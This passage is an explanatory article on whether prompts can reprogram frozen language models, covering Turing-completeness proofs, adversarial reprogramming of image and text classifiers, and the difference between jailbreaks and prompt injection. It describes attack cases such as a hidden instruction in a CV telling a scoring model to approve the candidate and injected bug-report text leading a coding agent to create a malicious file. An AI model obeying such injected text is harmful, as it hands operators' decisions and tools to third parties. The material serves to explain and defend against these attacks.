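# Can prompts reprogram a deployed AI model, and what does that mean for its security?

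## What is fixed in a deployed model, and what would it mean to reprogram it?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and continues it. What it writes depends mainly on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves unchanged while customers use the model. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it produces its answer. A model whose weights nobody changes is called frozen, and the only way to influence it is through its input.

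The same frozen model can still translate a contract or sort customer complaints, depending on the text it receives, and people call this "programming" or "reprogramming" the model. The security worry is that if text can reprogram a model, anyone who can get text into its input may be able to reprogram it. How far that inference holds depends on what "reprogram" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

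### One request, step by step

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who run open models, gives a small example with most parts of a deployment. The operator (whoever deploys the model) has written a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model, in this case to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate. A user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model is Zephyr-7B, which has about seven billion weights.

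Before the model runs, ordinary software joins the operator's sentence and the user's question into one text. It puts a marker in front of each and another at the end to show where the assistant's reply starts. It also cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary, so the network receives a single row of numbers.

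The network uses that row to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This is written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ), where the x's are tokens and θ stands for the weights. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the row and runs the network again on the longer row. This loop, called autoregressive decoding, stops at an end marker or at a preset limit, here 128 new tokens. The reply in this example began "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye" and gave the answer as none.

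None of this changed θ. With a different system prompt, the same seven billion numbers would have produced a different reply. The markers are also entries in the row. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. For the helicopter question, a model might write that helicopters are machines and that the user is probably joking. These tokens join the row like any others and shape what follows, so they can serve as working memory, holding partial results for later steps to use. The context window limits how long the row can grow. It is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once, and it includes the response itself, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.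 Windows have become large, and in March 2026 Anthropic made one of a million tokens generally available for two of its models, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

In a real product, much of that space goes to text that neither the operator nor the user wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, the software searches a document collection and pastes the passages it finds into the same row. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as one continuous stream of tokens, which markers divide into roles. Each role should carry different authority. System text should outrank the user's text, and the model should treat a retrieved web page as information, not as instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI calls its framework for deciding which instructions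 apply the Chain of Command.

Developers train models to respect such a ranking, but data and instructions still reach the model through the same channel. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of these applications to this shared channel.

### The comparison with a computer

A computer's processor is fixed in a similar way. Its circuits do not change after manufacture, but it can run payroll software or a flight simulator because each program is loaded into memory as input.

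In the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Different tables perform different tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting lists. Turing then showed that a universal machine, with a single fixed table, can simulate any other machine by reading that machine's description and input from its tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can also simulate any of these machines, given enough time and memory.

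In this comparison, the weights correspond to the rule table and the prompt to the contents of the tape. Programmers already treat prompts somewhat like programs. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests thinking of the operator's message as a function definition and the user's message as its arguments. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) goes further and treats prompts as software, with versions, staged releases and rollbacks. The comparison also has a mathematical basis, since researchers have proved that one fixed transformer (the network design behind most language models) can run any program encoded in its prompt, although they constructed the weights for that purpose.

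The comparison is looser for models that companies train and sell. A processor carries out the same instruction the same way every time, but a language model's output varies, and OpenAI warns that two snapshots of models from one family can respond differently to the same prompt. Memory also works differently, because a conventional program stores a variable in a memory cell and reads it back later, whereas a model has to recover the value from the text so far. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language for writing programs as prompts, describes a version that relies on the model to keep track of variables, and finds that this becomes fragile as prompts get longer and more complex.

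### Four meanings of "reprogramming"

In its weakest sense, reprogramming a model means selecting a behaviour it already has. For example, a hotel might tell its chatbot to answer Spanish guests in Spanish, which the model learned in training. *Whispering to a Blackbox* (2026) compares this kind of prompt to a librarian who leads a reader to the right shelf, because the knowledge is already in the model's frozen weights.

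People also mean giving the model a new task. OpenAI's guide shows how a shop might do this by putting three product reviews in the prompt, labelled positive, neutral and negative, after which the model labels further reviews without any fine-tuning (extra training that changes the weights). Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, define reprogrammability as the capacity of a fixed network to be redirected toward tasks outside its original training task. Simplified, their formula is

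f′(x) = O(f(I(x))).

Here I turns an input from the new task into something the old network can process, f is that network with its weights unchanged, and O translates its output into an answer to the new task. In one of the paper's examples, f is an image classifier trained on everyday photographs, I adds a learned pattern to a medical image, and O maps the classifier's old labels to medical ones. That task is plainly new to the classifier, but it is much harder to tell whether a task is new to a language model, because its training text held examples of almost everything, very likely including product reviews with ratings attached.

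A far stronger claim is that a prompt can make the model execute any algorithm. Suppose four flatmates give a chatbot their rules for shared costs: go through the receipts in order, keep a running balance for each person, skip anyone who was away that week, and list the payments that settle everything. If the claim is true, the model would follow these rules on a list of receipts of any length, memory permitting, and would do the same for any other set of rules. A correct answer on a short list is modest evidence for this, since a shortcut or a lucky guess could give the same answer.

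Finally, reprogramming a model can mean turning it against its operator or user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows the instruction, the candidate has taken over a decision that belonged to the recruiter.

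Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Switching to Spanish on request doesn't show that a chatbot can run a procedure over ten thousand receipts, and the proof about specially constructed weights doesn't show whether a hidden line in a CV will sway a particular recruitment product. For security, it matters at least as much that a model may be very bad at executing algorithms and still be easy to turn against its owner. The CV attack doesn't need a universal machine, or even a new task. The model can already approve candidates, so the attacker only has to trigger an approval in the wrong case.

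### The model and the system around it

A deployed product wraps the model in ordinary software that assembles the prompt, reads the output and determines what happens next. When a model "sends an email", it writes text that names an email function and supplies the contents, and the surrounding program calls the function. That program also holds the permissions, such as which mailbox it may use and whether a person has to confirm. Memory across conversations can be as simple as stored text that the software puts back into the prompt. Filters inspect the model's input or output, and some are language models too.

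A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. NIST describes a cycle in which the software prompts the model, uses the output to select and call a function, and includes the result in the model's next prompt. Each cycle can therefore bring in text from outside.

In a deployed model, only the weights are fixed. The operator can rewrite the system prompt or attach a new tool at any time. The provider may also move customers to a newer model, which is why OpenAI recommends that operators pin their products to a dated snapshot. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* lists changes in the inputs, the model, and the surrounding system as three sources of drift for a prompt in use. An operator may therefore learn little about a product's current security from a test run months earlier, even if the weights are identical.

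How much damage a misled model can do depends largely on this outer layer. If the CV scorer can only output a number, the worst result is a wrong score. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads bug reports and repairs the code. Its input is written p‖d, where p is the operator's task, d is the report, and ‖ means that the software joins the two strings. A stranger who adds a request to d may get the agent to create a malicious file. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. The agent's attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can supply input that affects the system, includes any public bug-report form.

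### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who looks for a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attack targets the restrictions that the developer or operator imposed.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is typically a third party who places instructions in material that the system will process, such as an email, a web page or a CV. The model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The user may only have asked for a summary. NIST calls this attack indirect prompt injection and points out that the user is often the victim.

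People don't agree on how to use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking". Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. His criterion for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application joins trusted text with untrusted text. By that criterion, a customer whose message overrides the system prompt of a shop's AI assistant is also performing prompt injection, and NIST calls such cases "direct prompt injection". The techniques overlap too, since wording that works in a jailbreak can also go into a poisoned web page. Asking who wrote the text and whose wishes the model went against is usually more informative than choosing between the two terms.

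### What the attacker can reach

Three claims about such attacks need separate support: that a suitable prompt exists, that an attacker can find it, and that the resulting behaviour can do harm. Whether an attacker can find the prompt depends a great deal on their access. The model's tools and permissions mostly affect whether the behaviour can do harm.

An attacker who has the weights, as anyone can with an openly released model, can calculate how small changes to the input would shift the output and use those calculations to guide a search. Such an attacker can also use inputs outside the model's vocabulary. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a table with one entry per token. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, so it can use only the vectors in that table. A soft prompt consists of freely chosen vectors, most of which match no token, so nobody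 can type it. (Ye, Cai and colleagues instead distinguish fixed prompts from learnable ones. For security, it seems more useful to classify prompts by the access they require, because a search program can learn a string of ordinary tokens too.) Someone with the weights may skip prompts and retrain the model until it stops refusing, in which case the model is no longer frozen.

Most attackers of a commercial service can only send text. NIST separates those with query access, who can submit a prompt, look at the reply and try again, from those who control only a resource that the model will read later, such as a web page, and who may never see what the model did with it. Neither group can supply a soft prompt, so an experiment in which freely chosen vectors force a behaviour does not show that typed words could. But access to one model's weights can help someone attack another model. NIST notes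 that some attack strings that researchers find by searching on open models also work on closed models that outsiders can reach only by sending text.

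## Can an input alone give a trained network a new task?

The first demonstration, in 2018, used image classifiers and gave the attacker a large advantage, access to the network's weights. Researchers already knew how to fool such classifiers with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause either any error or a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. A well-placed sticker, for example, might make a self-driving car react to a stop sign that isn't there. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) looked for a single addition to the input that would make a classifier perform a different task of the attacker's choosing, and do so correctly on images for which the attacker had not worked out the answer. In adversarial reprogramming, as they called it, the model stays frozen and the attacker changes only its input.

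### A frame of pixels

The victim is a network f that takes a large photograph and returns one of the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The attacker wants to compute some other function g on small images x̃. The attack follows the scheme O(f(I(x))) from the previous section, with h_f as the input map I and h_g as the output map O. It works if

h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃).

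In the experiments, the input map put the small image in the middle of a large canvas and surrounded it with a frame of coloured pixels. This frame was the program, and it was the same for every image. The output map was a list matching ImageNet labels to answers, which the attackers wrote by hand before searching for a frame. In the counting task, the small image measured 36 by 36 pixels and showed one to ten white squares, and the canvas measured 299 by 299. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

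To find the frame, the attackers started with an array W of adjustable numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a mask M that is 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else. The frame is tanh(W ⊙ M). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and tanh squeezes every value into the range between −1 and 1 that the network's ordinary images occupy. Adding the frame to the padded small image X̃ gives the network's input, X_adv = X̃ + tanh(W ⊙ M). The attackers then solved

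Ŵ = argmin over W of [ −log P(h_g(y) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖² ].

Here y is the correct answer, h_g(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it (the paper uses h_g for the list in both directions), and P is the probability that the network gives to that label. The first term is large when this probability is low. The second penalises large entries in W, which reduces overfitting. At each step, the attackers' software works backwards through the frozen network to calculate how a small change to each entry of W would affect the total, and then adjusts W. For the counting task, it tuned more than 260,000 numbers. Once the frame exists, using it takes little computation, since the attacker only has to add it to an image and look up the resulting label.

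### What six classifiers could do

Elsayed and colleagues tried this on six networks that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.0–97.5% |
| The same digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8–97.2% |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 58.6–69.1% |
| Handwritten digits, networks with random weights | 10.3–45.4% for five, 93.3% for one |

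The digit scores come from test images that played no part in the search, and they are close to the scores on the training images, so the frame was not fitted only to its training examples. The shuffled digits test whether the networks were reusing features learned from photographs, which digits slightly resemble. Shuffling left nothing that looked like an image, yet accuracy hardly changed, and for some networks it rose.

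Reprogramming worked less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. These networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories with 76 to 80% accuracy, but after reprogramming they classified fewer than 70% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. That is about what one would expect from a fully connected network, a plain design with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The frame apparently gave access to only part of what the networks could do with images.

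Adversarial training, a standard defence, made almost no difference. In this method, developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. One network trained this way still classified 97.5% of digits correctly after reprogramming, the same as the ordinary version. This makes sense because adversarial training protects against small changes to familiar images, whereas the frame is a large change and the digits are unfamiliar.

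The attackers could also hide the program. They shrank the frame, made it almost invisible, and in one experiment hid both the frame and a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph. All of these versions worked, but with lower accuracy.

### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Adding the same pattern to every input may seem too crude to give a network a new task. For a linear model, it is. Suppose such a model receives the data x̃ and the program θ side by side. Its output is

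v₁ᵀx̃ + v₂ᵀθ,

where v₁ and v₂ are fixed weights. The program appears only in the second term, which is the same number for every x̃. An attacker can use it to push all outputs up or down, and so favour one class, but cannot change how the output depends on the data.

If a model outputs 2a − b + 3p, where a and b are data and p is the program, setting p to 5 adds 15 to every output. But raising b by one lowers the output by one whatever p is, so no program can make the model perform a task in which the output should rise with b.

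Reprogramming therefore needs the program and the data to interact. Many networks allow this through units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the sum above goes through a ReLU, the output becomes max(0, 2a − b + 3p), and a strongly negative p switches the unit off for all ordinary data. In a network with many ReLUs, a program can change how the network processes data by switching some of them off. This makes reprogramming possible in principle, but a good program may not exist for a particular task.

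### The puzzle of untrained networks

Networks with random weights have these nonlinear units too, and theoretical work had suggested that wide random networks are rich enough to support many tasks. It was therefore surprising that five of the six untrained networks scored between 10 and 45% on digits, where guessing gives about 10%, while the sixth reached 93%. Elsayed and colleagues suspected a mundane cause, such as badly scaled starting weights, but said they couldn't tell whether these networks had no good frames or the search had failed to find them.

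Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, worked on both possibilities. On existence, they proved a result about two-layer networks of the form

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼᵀx),

with random weights, d numbers as input, and k units, where k is at most d. The attacker's task is to tell apart two classes that sit at opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each data point is a noisy copy of its class's corner, with some coordinates flipped.

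Their program depends on the weights. Some units push the output towards the correct answer for this task, and others towards the wrong one. The program should leave the helpful units alone and give each unhelpful unit a negative shift large enough to switch it off. Finding an input pattern that produces these shifts means solving k linear equations in d unknowns. If the weights are random and k is no larger than d, a solution exists with probability 1. Under some limits on the noise and the scale of the data, the expected accuracy gets arbitrarily close to 100% as d grows.

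They also proved that training can take this property away. Suppose a two-layer network trains indefinitely, in infinitesimally small steps, on two classes that are very cleanly separated. Each of its units then either fades to zero or ends up pointing in one of just two directions. If the attacker fixes the output code in advance, then for about half of all possible task directions every program has an accuracy of at most

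½ + ½·exp(−2dτ²cos²α),

where τ is smaller the noisier the task is, and α is the angle between the task's direction and the difference between the two learned directions. Unless the task gets noisier too quickly as d grows, this bound falls towards one half, which is no better than guessing. It is a rare example of a proof that no suitable input exists, but it covers a very idealised kind of training, and Englert and Lazić left testing it in experiments to future work.

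Englert and Lazić's own experiments used six realistic image networks with random weights. These contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so under the default settings it behaves as if the layers weren't there. They passed a single batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to record averages, then froze everything. They tried a frame like the one from 2018 and also a blend, in which the digit is stretched to full size and mixed with the program. The blend generally worked better. When it was about 4.6% digit and the rest program, five networks scored between 88.8% and 91.8% on digits, and the sixth scored 72.0%.

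This makes it much more likely that good programs existed and that the earlier search missed them. It doesn't prove that normalisation explains the earlier failures, because some of these networks weren't the ones from 2018 and the blend was new.

Training probably matters more when the program has fewer adjustable settings. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) used two frozen classifiers that recognise upright digits to classify sideways digits as odd or even. The input map could only choose one of four rotations, and the output map could assign each of the ten digit labels to "odd" or "even". With both maps free, the error was about 1% for one network and 0.6% for the other. With the input map fixed, it was 40% and 35%, and with random weights in place of trained ones, it was 44% and 51%. A choice of four rotations allows far less control than a hundred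 thousand adjustable pixels, so nearly all of the ability has to come from the trained network.

The same paper identifies two problems that can limit reprogramming even with unlimited data. The frozen network may give the same label to two inputs that need different answers, in which case no output map can separate them. Or the labels may carry enough information, but the permitted output maps are too restricted to use it. The paper proves that, for a classifier that reveals only its labels, the losses from these two problems add up exactly to the gap between the best reprogrammed model and the best possible predictor.

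### From pixels to words

A frame of pixels works because pixel values, unlike words, can vary smoothly. For text, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a learned substitution table. The table replaces each token of the attacker's text with a token from the victim classifier's vocabulary, chosen according to the five tokens around that position. In one experiment, the classifier sorted questions by topic and the attacker wanted it to sort surnames by origin. The table turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string that included "world", "city" and "university". The classifier labelled the string as a question about a location, the label the attacker had assigned to Scottish surnames.

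When the attacker had access to the weights, the reprogrammed classifiers were between 83.5 and 99.7% accurate on the new tasks. The researchers also tested an attacker who sees only the label the classifier returns. This attacker's software tries substitutions, scores a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and becomes more likely to repeat substitutions that succeed. Its accuracy was between 68.6 and 95.0%. This attacker still had to know the classifier's vocabulary, and the method needed careful tuning.

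Neekhara and colleagues noted that a full translation model could serve as the input map, but an attacker with enough computing power to run one might as well train a classifier for the new task instead of using the victim model. They therefore compared their attack with a small one-layer classifier trained from scratch. The attack did better in every case when the attacker had access to the victim model's weights.

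In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues then made image classifiers process text and DNA. Their program turns each token into a small coloured patch and arranges the patches in a grid, so a film review becomes a picture. One reprogrammed image network found splice junctions in DNA (the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene) with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the best sequence classifier the researchers trained from scratch. The benefit of training again varied. Networks with random weights usually did much worse, but the most accurate reprogrammed network on film reviews was an untrained vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. Judging a review depends largely on which words occur in it, and a random network may preserve enough of that information.

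### One framework for several techniques

Ordinary users of language models also give a frozen network new tasks through its input. In their survey, Ye and colleagues argue that model reprogramming, prompt tuning and plain instructions are all instances of the scheme O(f(I(x))). The three methods differ mainly in what someone adds, where it enters the network, and how the output becomes an answer.

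| Technique | What someone adds | Where it enters | How the output becomes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | A learned pattern, such as the pixel frame | The raw input, or the vectors that stand for tokens | A code from old labels to new ones |
| Prompt tuning | Learned vectors (a soft prompt) | The token vectors or deeper layers | Read directly, or through a rule or an added classifier |
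| Instructions and examples | Fixed text, usually written by hand | The raw input | Read directly, or after simple extraction |

On this view, the worked examples in a prompt have the same role as the frame around the squares. This classification is useful because results can carry over from one row to another, but it doesn't explain when reprogramming succeeds. Ye and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reprogramming mostly reuses the network's existing features or forces the network into new computations, and how complex a task can be before the weights have to change. They add that current methods do best on tasks close to what the model can already do.

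### The harms foreseen in 2018, and the limits of the demonstration

Elsayed and colleagues named theft of computing power as the most direct harm. For example, an attacker might get the image classifier behind an online photo service to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and then open spam accounts. The researchers were more concerned that someone could use a provider's machines for a task the provider's code of ethics forbids. They also mentioned that assistants could be repurposed as spies or spam bots.

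They compared their attack with "weird machines", in which crafted input makes a computer run an attacker's code, but noted that reprogramming a network gives no access to the host computer. They also considered recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and can be Turing-complete. An attacker who found inputs that made such a network perform a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, could chain these into arbitrary programs.

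The evidence that stealing computation this way is worthwhile is mixed. The attacker can need very little computation of their own. In the cross-modal experiments of Neekhara and colleagues, preparing a sequence of 500 tokens took 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while running a small text classifier took 162. But the attacker rarely gained much. On restaurant and shop reviews, for example, one reprogrammed image network reached 93.5% accuracy, while a text classifier trained from scratch reached 95.9%. The tasks in these papers are small classification problems with between two and fourteen possible answers, and none of the experiments involved getting a network to plan, write or act.

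The need for access to the model's weights was another limit, although later work has loosened it. According to *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026), attackers of closed services often use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates from the service's replies alone which changes to the program would help. This can take many queries. Learned programs also tend to work on only one model, sometimes only one saved version of it, so an attacker may have to start again when the provider updates the service.

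The output code matters most for judging the harm. In 2018 the attacker both wrote the code and read the answers. Anyone else would have seen only the photo classifier's ordinary labels, such as "ostrich". This kind of reprogramming lets an attacker steal computation, but unlike an ordinary adversarial example, it doesn't let an outsider mislead the people who rely on the classifier.

An elaborate code can also account for much of the accuracy that people credit to the input. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026) left the input pattern untrained and fitted only an output map, using all 1,000 of the frozen network's scores. This averaged 69.1% accuracy over twelve image tasks, against 60.8% for an earlier method that trained an input pattern and an output map together for 200 passes through the data. On house numbers, though, training the pattern as well raised accuracy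 from 60.6% to 84.7%. This doubt applies less to the 2018 experiments, because their code was an arbitrary list fixed in advance, so the new task had to come from the frame.

With a language model, the attacker often needs no code, because the model's output is already text and the user, or the software that calls its tools, accepts it as written.

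## How can one fixed transformer run any program written in its prompt?

Each pixel frame gave a frozen network only one small classification task. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer of finite size can compute any function a computer can compute, if its prompt contains the right program. They constructed this transformer by hand, so the theorem shows what the network design allows, not how any trained model works.

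### The theorem

Call the transformer Γ. Let φ be a function that takes a string of bits and returns a string of bits, and let x be one of its inputs. According to the theorem, there are a finite vocabulary, a transformer Γ and two conversion procedures, tokenize and readout, such that every computable φ has a finite program text π for which

readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

for every x on which φ has a value. The dot joins two texts, and "generate" is autoregressive decoding with Γ. Tokenize turns the bits of x into tokens, and readout extracts the answer from what Γ has written. The full prompt, π followed by the encoded input, is a hard prompt.

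The theorem is strong largely because the vocabulary, Γ and the two procedures are the same for all functions, and the text π depends on φ but not on x. If φ is the flatmates' procedure for settling shared costs, a single text has to produce the right payments for every list of receipts, however long. If a program never halts on some input, Γ keeps generating tokens forever, just as a computer would keep running.

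Earlier proofs produced a separate transformer for each function. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that older results imply a universal transformer exists, because a transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine. But that transformer would be cumbersome to write down, while theirs is explicit and simple enough to analyse.

They also rule out three ways the theorem could be true but uninteresting. Γ can't store all the functions in its weights, because there are infinitely many functions and the weights take up a finite number of bits. The program text can't just list the answers, because it is finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs. The computation can't all happen in tokenize and readout, because they run in time proportional to the length of the input and the answer, and by the time hierarchy theorem some computable functions need far more time than that.

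### A machine that fits into a prompt

To prove the theorem, Qiu and colleagues needed programs that a transformer could read easily. Turing machines are awkward because they can have any number of states and tapes, while Γ has to handle all of them with one vocabulary. So the researchers designed a simpler device, the two-tape Post–Turing machine. Its tapes, A and B, are infinite in both directions. Every cell holds 0 or 1, blank cells hold 0, and each tape has a head that rests on one cell. A program is a list of instructions numbered from 0, which the machine carries out in order unless one makes it jump.

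| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `AL`, `AR`, `BL`, `BR` | Move the head on that tape one cell left or right |
| `A0`, `A1`, `B0`, `B1` | Write 0 or 1 in the cell under that head |
| `A?k`, `B?k` | If the cell under that head holds 1, jump to instruction k |
| `A!k`, `B!k` | If the cell under that head holds 0, jump to instruction k |
| `#` | Halt |

These instructions are enough for any computation. Imitating one state of an ordinary two-tape Turing machine takes 27 of them. Three are tests that determine which of the four possible pairs of symbols is under the heads. The other 24 form a block of six for each pair, which writes, moves the heads and jumps to the code for the next state.

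A blank cell reads as 0, so a machine can't distinguish a 0 in the input from a blank cell past the end. The construction therefore stores each bit as a pair of cells, with 10 for a 0 and 11 for a 1, which leaves 00 to mean "blank". The answer uses the same code and starts at cell 0 of tape A, where the input also started.

Most instructions in a program can be written in the prompt as a single token each. A jump also needs a destination, and a finite vocabulary can't have a token for every possible destination because a program can be any length. The prompt therefore gives the jump's distance in unary, with `+ + +` for three instructions forward and `- -` for two back, followed by `@`. The token `^` opens the program and `$` closes it.

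That makes 13 tokens for instructions, three for distances and two for the ends of the program. Γ uses two more, `=` and `/`, to record whether it made a jump, and another three, `:`, `0` and `1`, to write the answer. The whole vocabulary has 23 tokens.

### A program that flips one bit

A very short program shows how the parts fit together. It takes a single bit and returns the opposite bit.

| Number | Instruction | Purpose |
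|---|---|---|
| 0 | `AR` | Move to the second cell of the pair, which holds the bit itself |
| 1 | `A?4` | If it holds 1, go to instruction 4 |
| 2 | `A1` | Otherwise, write 1 |
| 3 | `#` | Halt |
| 4 | `A0` | Write 0 |
| 5 | `#` | Halt |

The jump from instruction 1 to instruction 4 covers a distance of three, so the program text is

`^ AR A? + + + @ A1 # A0 # $`

Γ works out the contents of the imaginary machine's tape from its chain of thought, which records the steps the machine has taken. Because Γ has no actual tape to hold the input, Tokenize encodes the input as the steps that would have written it on tape A. These steps first move the head two cells to the right for each bit, then write the bits from right to left on the way back. A 0 becomes `AL AL A1`, which leaves the right-hand cell blank, and a 1 becomes `AL A1 AL A1`.

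These invented steps would also advance the count Γ uses to find its next instruction. With an input of 0, five steps have gone by, so Γ would start at instruction 5. Tokenize corrects this by adding an invented jump back to instruction 0.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair on tape A at the start | 10 | 11 |
| Encoded input | `AR AR AL AL A1 = - - - - - @` | `AR AR AL A1 AL A1 = - - - - - - @` |
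| What Γ writes | `AR / A1 : 1 $` | `AR = + + + @ A0 : 0 $` |
| Pair on tape A at the end | 11 | 10 |

With input 0, Γ writes `AR`, and the head moves to cell 1, which is blank. The jump condition fails, so Γ writes `/` and continues to instruction 2, `A1`. At instruction 3 the machine halts. Γ then writes `:`, translates the pair 11 back into a 1 and ends with `$`. With input 1, cell 1 holds a 1, so Γ records a jump of three and continues with `A0`. The pair is now 10, and the answer is 0.

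The paper's definition of the record includes `#` among the steps written down, but Γ never writes `#` and goes straight to `:`. The slides for the paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Prompting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues), show the same behavior in a complete run of a 37-instruction program that checks whether a string of brackets balances. Γ writes 142 tokens to find that two opening brackets don't balance, and 108 of those tokens record jumps that it made.

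### How attention reads the record

At every step, Γ has to work out from the text so far where the heads are, what is in the cells under them, and which instruction is next. It does this mainly with attention, which lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Attention gives every token so far a score, which is the dot product of two vectors, and then returns a weighted average of information from those tokens. Γ uses hardmax attention, in which the token with the highest score gets all the weight and tied tokens share it equally.

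The position S of head A is the number of `AR` steps so far minus the number of `AL` steps. Attention can't compute this sum directly, because it produces averages. If the text has m tokens, it can give S/m, and it can also give 1/m, which is the share of tokens that are the opening `^`. Γ then applies layer normalisation, here an operation that rescales a vector to length 1. The unwanted m cancels, and what remains is

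u(S) = (S, 1) / √(S² + 1).

Two tokens with the head in the same position have the same u, so the dot product of their vectors is exactly 1. If the positions differ, it is less than 1.

To read the current cell, Γ must find the most recent step that wrote to it. It gives each token a score of 1 if the token wrote on tape A and 0 otherwise, then adds the dot product of the token's u with the current u. It also subtracts a tiny penalty that is smaller for later tokens, so ties go to the latest write.

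In the bit-flip program with input 1, the head is on cell 1 after the first step, and u(1) is about (0.71, 0.71). The earlier write to cell 1 scores about 2. The write to cell 0, where u(0) = (0, 1), scores about 1.71, and tokens that wrote nothing score at most 1. Attention therefore picks the write to cell 1 and returns the value 1. With input 0, no token has written to cell 1, so the write to cell 0 has the highest score. A further check shows that this write was to a different cell, so Γ treats cell 1 as blank.

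Γ finds the next instruction in a similar way. It adds 1 for each ordinary step and each jump not made, adds 1 for each `+` and subtracts 1 for each `-`. The total is the number of the next instruction, which attention then looks up in the program text. To decide whether to jump, Γ uses the ReLU units described earlier. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. Here a is 1 when the instruction is `A?`, and b is 1 when the cell holds 1. The result is 1 for input 1, so Γ writes `=`, and 0 for input 0, so it writes `/`.

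All of this takes a fixed number of operations with very simple weights, whose absolute values are all 0, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Qiu and colleagues implemented the construction in Python and published the code. The design gives Γ no way to distinguish the steps it wrote from invented steps in the encoded input, so anyone who controls the input text controls what Γ treats as its own history.

### What a run costs

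Most instructions add a single token to the record. A jump adds its distance plus two, which is at most a constant for any given program. A computation that takes t steps on a two-tape Turing machine therefore needs O(t) tokens of reasoning, or at most a constant times t. Turing machines with more tapes can be faster, but simulating them on two tapes multiplies the number of steps by a factor of log t, so the general bound is O(t log t). A transformer designed for one particular function can use O(t) tokens, so a single universal model is only slightly less efficient.

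The record still gets long. Ignoring constants, a computation of a million steps takes about 20 million tokens, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Γ needs access to the entire record, so even a million-token window would be much too small.

Γ also needs precise arithmetic. The vectors for neighbouring cells get closer together the farther the cells are from the starting point. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product of the two vectors is only about half a trillionth less than 1. The 16-bit numbers common in deployed models are far too coarse to represent this difference. But such gaps shrink no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text, so the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of that length. For an input of n bits, O(log(n + t)) bits of precision are enough.

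### Why the chain of thought is necessary

A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it can carry out no more operations in sequence on a long input than on a short one. It can do more work in parallel on a longer input, but many problems seem to require a long chain of dependent steps.

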